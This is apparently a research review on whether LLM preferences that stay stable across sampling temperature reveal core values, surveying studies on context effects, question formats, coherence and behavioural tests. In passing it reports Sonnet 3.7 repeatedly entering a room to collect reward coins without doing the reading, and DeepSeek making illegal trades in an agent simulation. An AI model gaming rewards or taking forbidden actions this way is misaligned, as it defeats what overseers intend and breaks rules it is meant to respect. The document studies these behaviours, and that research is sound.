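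Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the effect of context came entirely from the reasoning the model wrote, which differs between tasks. They had Llama-3.3-70B give only the name of its choice, and the number of significant tests rose from 22 to 41 of 60. This doesn't mean that the effect grew, because answers without reasoning were also more consistent, which makes small differences easier to detect. The North–South gap moved less than it did with reasoning. The result confirms that context changes the logits themselves, so unlike temperature, it can reverse a one-word choice.

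According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model's choices between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. They add that the test covered one model family and a narrow scenario about welfare.

A change of context is a less neutral test than a paraphrase. A person might sensibly name different countries in a cheerful travel video and a school essay without changing their mind about either country. The instructions also differed in more than the type of text. In the reworded prompts, for example, the model had to make its case in the Reddit post but examine both countries in the school essay. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user wants.

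### Exchange rates between outcomes

In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues tested the kind of preferences that *Utility Engineering* measured. The same five models compared 50 outcomes, including sums of money, lives saved in seven world regions, animals saved, more computing power for an AI, the model's own shutdown, and nuclear war. The researchers gave each model every pair ten times in each order and context, then fitted a separate Thurstonian utility model for each context.

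The overall ranking of outcomes was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Most of this agreement comes from outcomes that are ranked far apart, such as curing Alzheimer's disease and nuclear war. The order of similar outcomes was less stable. Among outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71 across models and was only 0.42 for Qwen3-30B. Across all outcomes, 61% changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

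Some of these changes involve the comparisons that matter most for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, what the paper calls "preventing AI self-modification" ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. This was true for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

An exchange rate is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, both measured from a zero point at which nothing changes. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the highest rate among the five contexts by the lowest. The median result averaged 2.47 across the five models, and was 2.15 for Llama-3.3-70B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

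Because this measure compares the highest rate with the lowest, random error always raises it. A typical error of about 40% in each context would be enough to produce a median of 2.47. Errors that large are unlikely for most outcomes, since each utility is based on 980 answers per context. They are more plausible for outcomes that the model barely distinguishes from no change, because dividing by a number close to zero makes the rate very unstable. This may explain why the rates for 5% of pairs in Mistral Small 4 varied by a factor of 155 or more.

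For money and human life, the median factor was 1.89. Trhlik and colleagues infer that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between contexts. This would be right if utility grew in proportion to money. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the equivalent sum would have to change by a factor of more than 1.89.

The factor of 2.47 can't be compared with the 5% for temperature, because the factor is the size of a change in utilities and the 5% is the share of tests on countries that were significant. The researchers don't report exchange rates at different temperatures. For one-word choices, temperature should leave exchange rates unchanged, because it scales all the utilities by the same factor and so preserves their ratios. An exchange rate could therefore stay the same when the temperature changes and still more than double when the model writes a Reddit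 post.

### Roles, topics and languages

Temperature also had the smallest effect in *GYROval*, which compares more models and different changes. The benchmark has 224 everyday scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action. Half set obedience against personal freedom, and half set religious or traditional authority against a secular outlook. A model's score is the share of its choices that favor freedom or the secular option.

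Twenty models answered in English at temperature 0. Eleven of them also answered at the temperature that their developers recommend, and again at temperature 0 in Russian. The researchers ranked the models by score under each condition and measured how well the rankings agreed:

| Change | Same scenarios? | Freedom: correlation (ceiling) | Secular: correlation (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
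| Language | Yes | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Topic | No | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role | No | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

"Role" is the model's part in the scenario, which may be to advise someone, act as an agent, choose on a person's behalf or judge what somebody else did. Each role has its own scenarios, so even models with perfectly stable values wouldn't rank in exactly the same order in all four. To estimate the highest correlation such models could reach, shown as the ceiling in the table, the researchers shuffled matched scenarios between roles and recalculated the correlation. They did the same for topics.

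The effects of temperature and language can be compared directly because the same eleven models answered the same scenarios. The effects of role and topic can also be compared with each other. To compare across the two pairs, we express each correlation as a percentage of its ceiling, the highest correlation possible. On the secular scale, the correlation was 99% of its ceiling when the temperature changed and 62% when the role changed.

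None of the eleven models' scores changed significantly with temperature. This is limited evidence of stability, because no score changed significantly between English and Russian either, after correction for the number of tests. With 112 scenarios per scale, the tests could easily miss small effects. The models' rankings changed more with language than with temperature, at least on the secular scale, where the correlation was 0.79 for language and 0.99 for temperature.

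However, these correlations measure whether the ranking of the models stays the same, not whether each model keeps its preferences. If a higher temperature moved every model's score halfway towards 50%, the ranking wouldn't change. Two of the eleven models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, also gave the same answers as each other throughout the English test, so it effectively compared only ten models.

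The order of the options could also make the ranking look more stable. The option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify it, and the order was the same in every run. A model that favored the second option would therefore get a high score in both languages and at both temperatures. The researchers found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but they no longer have the details needed to judge how sensitive the pilot was.

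Scores varied much more with role than with language. On average, the 20 models chose freedom or the secular option 80% of the time when judging other people and 57% of the time when acting as agents. Some of this difference may come from the scenarios, which differed between roles. But the gap between roles also varied widely by model. Scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 varied by at most 12 percentage points between roles, while the secular score of the Russian model A-vibe varied by 50. Switching from English to Russian changed scores by an average of 3 to 4 points.

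*GYROval* and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* draw opposite conclusions from similar levels of agreement between rankings. In an exploratory test for *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write texts in five contexts, then scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' rankings agreed with a Kendall's W of 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement, and they concluded that no ranking was independent of context. In *GYROval*, W for the four roles was 0.74 on one scale and 0.51 on the other, which the paper describes as a preserved ranking.

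The expected W for random rankings depends on how many rankings are compared, so these values need converting to average correlations first. The average correlation is 0.58 for the nine models' texts, and 0.65 and 0.35 for the roles. The results are therefore similar, and the disagreement is mostly about the standard. Trhlik and colleagues compare their result with perfect agreement, while *GYROval* compares its own with random order. Stability across temperatures at least approximately meets both standards, but stability across roles meets only the weaker one, which is agreement better than random order.

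### How much of a preference depends on the question format

Researchers who ask about the same outcome in different formats may also get different answers. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured how much the format matters. This is an independent paper from a research sprint in August 2026. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes related to their own welfare, such as shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, and being able to leave a distressing interaction. He used five formats and repeated every measurement five times:

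- a forced choice between two outcomes, in the wording of *Utility Engineering*
- a game in which the model collects points until a cost, stated in numbers, becomes too high
- the same kind of game with the cost described in words
- a direct request for an exchange rate
- a request to predict its own next choice

Hung used variance decomposition to separate the influence of the model from that of the format. This method splits each score into a part that stays the same across formats and a part that changes with them. Suppose one model prefers the kayak to the horse by 3 points in a forced choice, but prefers the horse by 1 point on a rating scale. A second model has the opposite preferences by the same margins. Averaged over the formats, the first model prefers the kayak by 1 point, which is the stable part. Its two scores lie 2 points above and below that average. Variance is calculated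 from squared values, so the stable part contributes 1 and the format-dependent part contributes 4. In this simplified example, 80% of the variance that distinguishes the models depends on the format.

In Hung's data the figure was 87.6%. The method itself could produce some of this, so he ran the same analysis on simulated data in which format had no effect. The result was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations. The figure for the real data stayed between 78% and 93% when he left out any one format, any one model, or four outcomes that didn't fit the verbal cost descriptions.

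The 87.6% figure describes only the differences between models, not the share of a model's preferences that comes from the format. If every model ranks shutdown last in all five formats, that shared preference counts in neither part. On four of the 15 outcomes, the models did not differ measurably.

The five formats may also measure different preferences. The number of points a model gives up to avoid an outcome doesn't have to match its guess about its own next choice, even if both answers are sincere. So low agreement between the formats doesn't necessarily mean that the models' preferences are unstable.

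The exchange-rate questions also produced a smaller share of usable replies (72%) than the game with costs in words (92%). Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis, so the 87.6% comes from five models. The models most inclined to refuse might have given a different result.

### Why more samples don't solve the problem

Hung didn't vary temperature, but his figures still show how little a better sampling setting could achieve. He calculates how well a model's preferences in one set of formats would predict its preferences in another, on a scale from 0 to 1:

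G = S / (S + F / n + E / (n · r))

Here S is the stable part of the variance, F is the part that depends on format, and E is the random variation between repeated measurements. n is the number of formats, and r is the number of repeats. With five formats and five repeats, G was 0.348.

More repeats shrink only the E term. If S is 12.4 and F is 87.6, a G of 0.348 implies that E is about 143, so a single measurement contains a lot of random variation. Removing all of it would raise G only to about 0.41. Lowering the temperature can reduce random variation, but it can't raise G above that level unless it also changes how the models respond to different formats. Adding formats shrinks both the F and E terms, and Hung calculates that a study would need about 38 formats to bring G up to 0.80.

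Żatuchin's analysis of different data is consistent with this. According to *GYROval*, his model predicted that taking 20 samples per question instead of one would raise a similar coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Free text, forced choices and reversed statements

Free text differs more from a forced choice than any of Hung's five formats do. *GYROval* reports a comparison from STONIC, a project that tested open-weight models on the same values in several formats. For each of 14 model configurations, the researchers correlated two rankings of the model's values, one from a 40-item questionnaire and one from its free-text completions of everyday situations. The median correlation was 0.04, so the questionnaire ranking predicted almost nothing about the free-text ranking. Nair and Wang also found only a weak correlation between one-word choices and long answers, but they scored the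 two differently.

One reason for the mismatch is that free text lets a model stay neutral. The CDEval paper, which introduced an earlier benchmark with two-option scenarios, examined six free-text answers from GPT-4 and found that five favored neither side. Six answers are far too few for a general estimate. But if the pattern is common, a forced choice can turn a balanced answer into a clear preference that looks stable at every temperature because the format rules out a neutral answer.

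Researchers disagree about whether a fixed list of answers generally makes models' values look stronger or weaker. *GYROval* cites one team that found survey answers became almost random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, and another that found cultural differences grew when models could answer freely. A third team found fairly consistent answers in both formats. The direction of the effect may depend on the questions and the models, so there is no simple way to use results from one format to correct results from another.

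Reversing a questionnaire's statements can show that it measures something other than the intended trait. Meyer and colleagues, whose work *GYROval* also describes, compared average ratings for ordinary and reversed statements on 29 psychological questionnaires. In people, the correlations between the two ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. In 56 language models, they ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with a set of statements also tended to agree more with their opposites.

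The researchers attribute 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers to habits of responding, such as a tendency to agree, compared with 9–16% in people's. Like a real preference, such a habit could easily persist across temperatures.

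## What stability would and would not show about core values

A core value is a preference that holds across situations and question formats, guides what a model does, and is among the last to give way in a conflict. The argument from stable answers to a core value has four steps:

1. The model's stated preference stays the same when temperature and top-p change.
2. A preference that came from chance would not stay the same.
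3. Something in the model must therefore produce the preference.
4. The model therefore has a core value.

The first step holds for many preferences, because temperature can't change which of two one-word answers is more likely. The second step is sound if "chance" means the sampler's random draws. If an indifferent model gave ten answers at each of five temperatures, the same option would win a majority at all five only about 1.5% of the time. A preference that persists is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and the third step follows.

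But a model can give a persistent answer for reasons other than its values. A model that favors the letter "A" will favor it at every temperature. Researchers can cancel that habit by averaging over both orders of the options, but this doesn't work when the habit is tied to the content of an option. In Ansari's experiment, for example, 17 would remain the most likely "random" number from Google's Gemma 3 at any temperature, but that is no evidence of what Gemma values.

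The argument fails at the fourth step. Training can produce both values and habits, which differ in how far they extend beyond the original question. A model that values kayaks should also recommend them to users, choose a good kayak more readily than a poor one, and give up something else to get one. A model with a habit of answering "kayak" may do none of this. A temperature sweep can't distinguish a value from a habit, because it repeats the same question.

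### Reliable answers and valid tests

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it gives the same result when they repeat it, and valid if it measures what they want to measure. Asking Gemma for a random number is very reliable, but it isn't a valid test of which numbers Gemma prefers. A temperature check tests reliability, and one-word answers pass it easily.

Agreement between several tests can support validity, but the philosopher of science William Wimsatt emphasized that the tests must be independent, so that one error couldn't affect them all. Tests at five temperatures aren't independent, because the same two logits determine the shares of "A" and "B" at every temperature. If a habit has distorted the logits, it has distorted all five results.

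Tagliabue and Dung use the same reasoning to design their welfare experiments. They argue that a single measure is easy to dismiss because it may be invalid. If several independent measures agree across many conditions, the best explanation is that they all measure the same thing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a preference reflects a real value and a 50% chance that it is a trained habit. Real values pass a temperature test 98% of the time, and habits pass it 95% of the time. A harder test, such as whether the preference predicts the model's behavior in a different task, passes 70% of real values but only 20% of habits. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the preference is a real value after each result:

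| Test | Real values that pass | Habits that pass | Chance of a real value after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 98% | 95% | 51% | 29% |
| Behavior in another task | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

If a preference passes the temperature test, the estimated probability that it reflects a core value hardly changes, because preferences that come from habit pass nearly as often. A failure would change the estimate more, but only 3.5% of preferences fail in this example.

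Repeating a test adds little evidence unless the new version could give a different result. Passing a second behavioral test would raise the estimate from 78% to 92% if that test were fully independent of the first, but would leave it at 78% if the two tests always gave the same result. Testing more temperatures is like the second case, so a sweep of twenty settings provides barely more evidence than a sweep of two.

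### What each account of preference predicts

Whether a stable answer is evidence of a value also depends on what a preference is. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models develop value systems as they grow larger, and that a utility function can describe these systems. Their evidence goes well beyond temperature. The preferences predicted choices not used in the fitting, and they survived translation into seven languages and changes in wording and labels. On this account, a change in temperature should add or remove noise without changing the utilities.

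Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs and object that a utility function is easy to find, because anyone can attach numbers to a finite list of options that a model ranks without cycles. The numbers then summarize the choices without explaining them. This is a good reason not to infer a value from the fit alone. It is less persuasive against the successful predictions of new choices, which wouldn't be possible if the model's answers were unrelated.

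Trhlik and colleagues propose that a model has a "context-indexed family of stances" rather than a single value system. They point out that models learn from text by people with very different values, and argue that later training mostly changes style. A model could then express different preferences in a news article than in a Reddit post. A bare question is also a context on this account, and in their data it led models to write in a formal, essay-like way and to hedge more than in any other context.

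Trhlik and colleagues' account predicts that rankings will hold across temperatures within a context but change between contexts. The one model whose temperature they varied behaved this way. Mazeika and colleagues' account also predicts that rankings will hold across temperatures, so varying the temperature can't distinguish the two accounts. Varying the context can, and the results favor Trhlik and colleagues' account for outcomes ranked close together. Outcomes ranked far apart mostly kept their order across contexts, which both accounts allow.

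Some philosophers don't look for a hidden source of the choices. On a dispositional account, such as Eric Schwitzgebel's, to prefer kayaks is to be disposed to choose them, recommend them, regret losing them and so on. Preferences come in degrees, because a person or a model can have only some of these dispositions. Interpretationists, whose approach Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply to language models, hold that a system has a preference if attributing one makes the best sense of its behavior as a whole, even if no particular part of the system stores that preference.

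On either account, a stable answer of "A" is weak evidence about a model's values by itself, because both concern a broad pattern of behavior and one forced choice is a very small part of it. Both accounts also include temperature in what is being studied. A model that picks the kayak 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5 has a stronger disposition to choose it at the lower setting, although its logits are the same.

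Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. If both are required, most of the evidence must come from other tests, because a temperature sweep changes neither the model's internal representations nor the situation in which it acts.

### One character or many

Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an actor who can play many characters and has no fixed identity. On this role-play view, sampling can select a character as well as a word. The character may have consistent preferences for the rest of the conversation, but a different draw at the start could have produced another character.

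For one-letter answers, a temperature sweep can't distinguish a model that plays a mix of characters from a model with a single character and a mild preference. Suppose that 70% of the time a model plays a character who always chooses the kayak, and 30% of the time it plays one who always chooses the horse. If "A" stands for the kayak, the model's first token would be "A" with a probability of 70%. A model with one character and a mild preference could have the same probability. In both cases, the share of "A" would be 84% at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2.

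Longer conversations could show whether the model takes on a character in each conversation or has a single mild preference across all of them. A researcher could have the model write a diary entry, make two copies of the conversation, and ask it to choose between a kayak and a horse in one copy and between a canoe and a pony in the other. If the diary entry had established a character, the model would always choose both boats or both animals in this simple example. If the model had a single mild preference, choosing the same category 70% of the time on each question, its two choices would match only 58% of the time.

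The copies matter because a model may make its answers consistent with its earlier ones. For this reason, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) began a new chat for each prompt when they used web interfaces in *Alignment Revisited*. With separate copies, each question comes with the same diary entry but without the model's answer to the other question.

The role-play view also predicts that raising the temperature will make answers vary most at the start of a conversation, before the character is settled, and less later on. Post-training may leave so few likely characters that even a high temperature rarely produces a different one. In that case, the preferences would be stable because the character is stable.

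Some evidence suggests that a change of role does not easily change a model's values. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which models' values stayed stable under many assigned personas. Tagliabue and Dung likewise suggest that coherent behavior across situations challenges some versions of the role-play view. But they add that nobody has turned the role-play view into a precise theory, so it can accommodate most results.

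Some philosophers have suggested that each conversation creates a separate individual. If so, conflicting answers in two conversations would be no more inconsistent than conflicting answers from two people. Whether "the model" has a core value would then depend on how many of these individuals share it.

### Which answers count as the model's own

Researchers who want a single answer have to choose a setting. Ajayi and colleagues used temperature 0 for their forced choices, which removes the random draws and lets researchers learn more from a small number of answers. But temperature 0 also hides how strong a preference is, and when the model reasons before answering, the single line of reasoning it produces may not be typical.

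Temperature 1 is arguably more neutral than other temperatures, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Slama and colleagues used it throughout. But it is still a choice. Post-training may have made the probabilities very lopsided for reasons unrelated to the options, and a company may deploy the same model at another setting.

The whole distribution of answers is the most informative measure. For a one-letter answer, a researcher can report it as the preference gap. For long answers, many complete replies at temperature 1 are a reasonable substitute. Anyone trying to predict what an AI agent will do should also test it at the temperature it will run at, as DeepSeek's illegal trades in the simulation by Libert and colleagues showed.

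### Why an unstable answer need not refute a value

Unstable preferences also don't necessarily mean that a model lacks values. People who value honesty sometimes lie, and the participants tested by Huang, Qin and colleagues often changed their answers to the same questions within one session. Psychologists developed the Thurstonian model for cases where a person has a preference but doesn't express it in every choice.

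A model can have a real but noisy preference in the same way. If it does, its contradictions become rarer as the options become more unequal. If a better kayak raises the gap from 1 to 3, the horse's share at temperature 1 should fall from 27% to 5%. A model that has no preference between the options, or always picks the first letter, would still choose the horse 50% of the time when averaged over both orders. Gradually changing the options can therefore reveal a value behind unstable answers in a way that changing the temperature can't.

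Unlike this kind of noise, systematic changes such as the context effects Trhlik and colleagues found are evidence against a single preference that holds in every context. They are still consistent with a value that depends on the situation, as when a person wants candor from a doctor and tact from a host.

Tagliabue and Dung warn that failed tests of model welfare are harder to interpret than successful ones, because a model might have preferences it can't observe in itself or can't express in the format of the test. The same caution applies to values, but if no failed test could count as evidence that a model lacks a value, successful tests would be weaker evidence that it has it.

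### Coherence under graded changes

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models respond sensibly when an option gets better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved A to the original, it should prefer the improved A to B. Otherwise its preferences are circular.

They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each, three worse and three better. In one of these seven-step "ladders", the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

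The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. Each comparison ran 20 times at temperature 0, ten in each order. A model passed for a given ladder and alternative if its rate of choosing the ladder option never fell from one step to the next.

Sixteen model configurations passed in 59.5% of cases on average. In one example from MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, an online presentation of the results, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose ordinary happiness over the alligator less often than it chose mild happiness, and it chose the most intense happiness less often than the step below. When choosing directly between two steps of the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The models could therefore tell the steps apart, but their choices against a third option didn't always reflect the difference.

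This is a much harder test than changing the temperature, because the sampling formula doesn't guarantee a pass. Most real failures would also have occurred at another temperature. If the preference gap decreases from one step to another in both orders of the options, the option's share falls at every temperature above 0.

But a pass doesn't always show coherence. A rate that never changes also never falls, so a model that always answered "A" would get 10 out of 20 at every step and pass every time. A model that always saved the alligator would pass as well. The table suggests that this matters:

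| Model | Never falls | Significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning off | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and the smallest share of significant trends, and its average curve was nearly flat. A flat curve can be coherent, because a model may rank any human life above any amount of brief happiness. Still, the pass rate and the count of circular preferences both partly reward decisiveness. Opus also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.

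Some failures are less serious than a circle. If a model chooses one step over the alternative in 18 of 20 answers and the next step in 17 of 20, it fails the test even though it prefers both steps to the alternative. A circle requires the rate to cross 50%. Ajayi and colleagues report that rates were usually close to 0 or 1, so many of the drops may be large, but the pass rate counts both kinds of failure equally.

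The failures were more common in some subjects than others. Among models without reasoning, the pass rate was 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for outcomes about life and species. The paper therefore rejects the explanation that the failures are just noise, but noise would produce such differences too, since it affects choices most when the options are nearly tied. The subjects also contain few ladders: three on personal freedom, one on religion and four on life and species.

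The evidence that models respond to the steps is stronger. For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues used most of the choices to fit a formula based on the step and the alternative, then predicted the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a random case in which the model picked the ladder option than to a random case in which it didn't. The average AUC was 92%, compared with 66% when they shuffled the steps. A habit tied to one sentence wouldn't produce this result, though a general association between words such as "intense happiness" and good outcomes might.

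The results don't support the claim that larger models have more coherent values. GPT-5.4 Mini had a higher pass rate than the full GPT-5.4, both with reasoning (74.3% against 58.6%) and without it (54.1% against 41.3%). Reasoning raised the pass rates of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's by 9.

MINT Lab takes the 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base as strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters, from which post-training selects. But the comparison with the other models may be unfair, because the researchers scored the base model from its token probabilities. If they didn't round these, even a tiny fall would count as a failure, while 20 greedy answers would not show it. The base model's choices followed the steps about as well as any other model's on the paper's measure of overall trend.

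### From general principles to particular choices

Gu and colleagues tested whether models apply the principles they state. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete versions. One is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In its concrete versions, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one person or, in another version, two.

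For each question, one study compared how often the model endorsed a principle across ten paraphrases with how often it followed that principle in concrete cases. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 always endorsed one principle but always followed the other.

Chance accounts for some of the difference. If a model followed each principle half the time in both general and concrete questions, the rates from ten answers of each kind would still differ by 0.18 on average. Some pairs also don't measure the same preference. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, while the concrete version tells the model it is Peter and asks which of two women he likes. A model can answer the first as a matter of fact and the second as a matter of taste without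 contradicting itself. The car example is a fairer test, because anyone who accepts the sacrifice to save more lives should swerve in both versions.

### Donations and refusals

Slama and colleagues looked for effects of models' preferences when nobody asks about them. They first had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. They also had the models rank 36 of the recipients in a list, and these rankings correlated with those from the pairwise comparisons at 0.91 to 0.92.

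In separate conversations, a user then asked for advice on where to donate, and the models tended to recommend the recipients they preferred. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.98 when the user offered two recipients, and 0.80 to 0.91 when the model had to divide $100,000 among 36.

These correlations are high partly because the questions are so similar. The advice about pairs matched the pairwise preferences more closely than the two measures of preference matched each other, although the second comparison used fewer recipients. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" may be close to paraphrases for a model. By Wimsatt's condition, how the model divided the money is better evidence, because the format of that task differs more from the preference questions.

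Refusals are even more independent. The researchers counted how many times they had to repeat a request before the model gave usable advice, and all five models refused more often when the request involved less-preferred recipients (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). The reasons they gave also differed by recipient. When three of the models refused to advise on their most preferred recipients, they called the choice a personal decision 96–99% of the time, compared with 51–61% for their least preferred.

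These refusals could come from a preference or from the controversy around the recipients. A model trained to avoid controversial organizations might both rank them low and decline to discuss them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing recipients that are equally controversial but the model ranks differently.

Preferences had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks that required the models to act as agents.

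### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this more directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They measured seven models' preferences with the method from *Utility Engineering*, then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcome.

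To check that the models were able to write better or worse, the researchers also varied other parts of the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make the greatest effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

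The preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so an average effect as large as that of the word "world-class" is very unlikely. The measured preferences were still coherent, since the fitted scores predicted 94% of new choices correctly.

Ackerman answers several objections in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online summary of the work. A reader suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did make the writing worse, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger effects, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve the writing compared with no outcome, which is evidence against the objection that the outcomes weren't attractive enough.

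Another explanation is that developers train assistants to do equally good work whoever benefits. A conscientious translator does the same, and we wouldn't conclude that the translator has no values. If so, the result would show that the preference gives way to a professional norm. That still counts against calling the preference a core value, since a core value should be among the last things to give way. The aversion to harm is a better candidate, because it changed the writing without any instruction to write badly.

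*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Models tended to choose the tasks they rated as more motivating, and higher ratings went with more effort and better performance. Ackerman points out that these ratings compare different tasks, while his experiment kept the task fixed and changed only the outcome. A model that rates a task highly may partly be predicting that it will do well. Both results can hold if models' reports about tasks predict their effort and performance better than their preferences about distant outcomes do.

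### Preferences with a price

Tagliabue and Dung's behavioral experiment comes closest to testing what a model gives up in a conflict. They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, using three wordings of the question 100 times each. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, and Sonnet 3.7 often mentioned AI and creativity.

Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's favorite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The researchers shuffled the rooms in every session, so a habit of picking the first room can't explain the results. They ran ten sessions per model under each of three conditions, all at temperature 1.

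In the "cost" condition, entering the favorite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In the "reward" condition, the favorite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20. The table gives the average number of letters read per session, with the favorite room first and the criticism room second:

| Model | Free choice | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
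| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

When Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 could choose freely, their stated interests predicted which letters they read. This is much better evidence of a preference than the same answer at five temperatures, because moving through rooms is a very different task from answering a question. But the pattern could also arise because reading a few letters about consciousness fills a model's context with that subject, making it more likely to pick another letter about it.

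Sonnet 4's preference nearly disappeared when the favorite room became expensive, and it reversed when the criticism room paid more. Tagliabue and Dung argue that the remaining interest is impressive, since people usually buy much less of something when its price rises tenfold. The comparison is doubtful because the coins had no use, and because a single fee let the model read every letter in a room, so the price per letter could be small.

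The rewards have a similar problem, since models received them for entering a room rather than for reading the letters. In some sessions, models walked in and out of the criticism room to collect coins without opening a letter. Sonnet 3.7 gathered about 1,150 coins per session this way. That behavior shows how easily a number labeled as a reward can attract a model, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would weigh one kind of letter against another.

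Opus 4 was the only model that read the most letters in its favorite room under all three conditions. With rewards, it read 0.3 more letters per session in that room than in the criticism room, a difference too small to be convincing after ten sessions.
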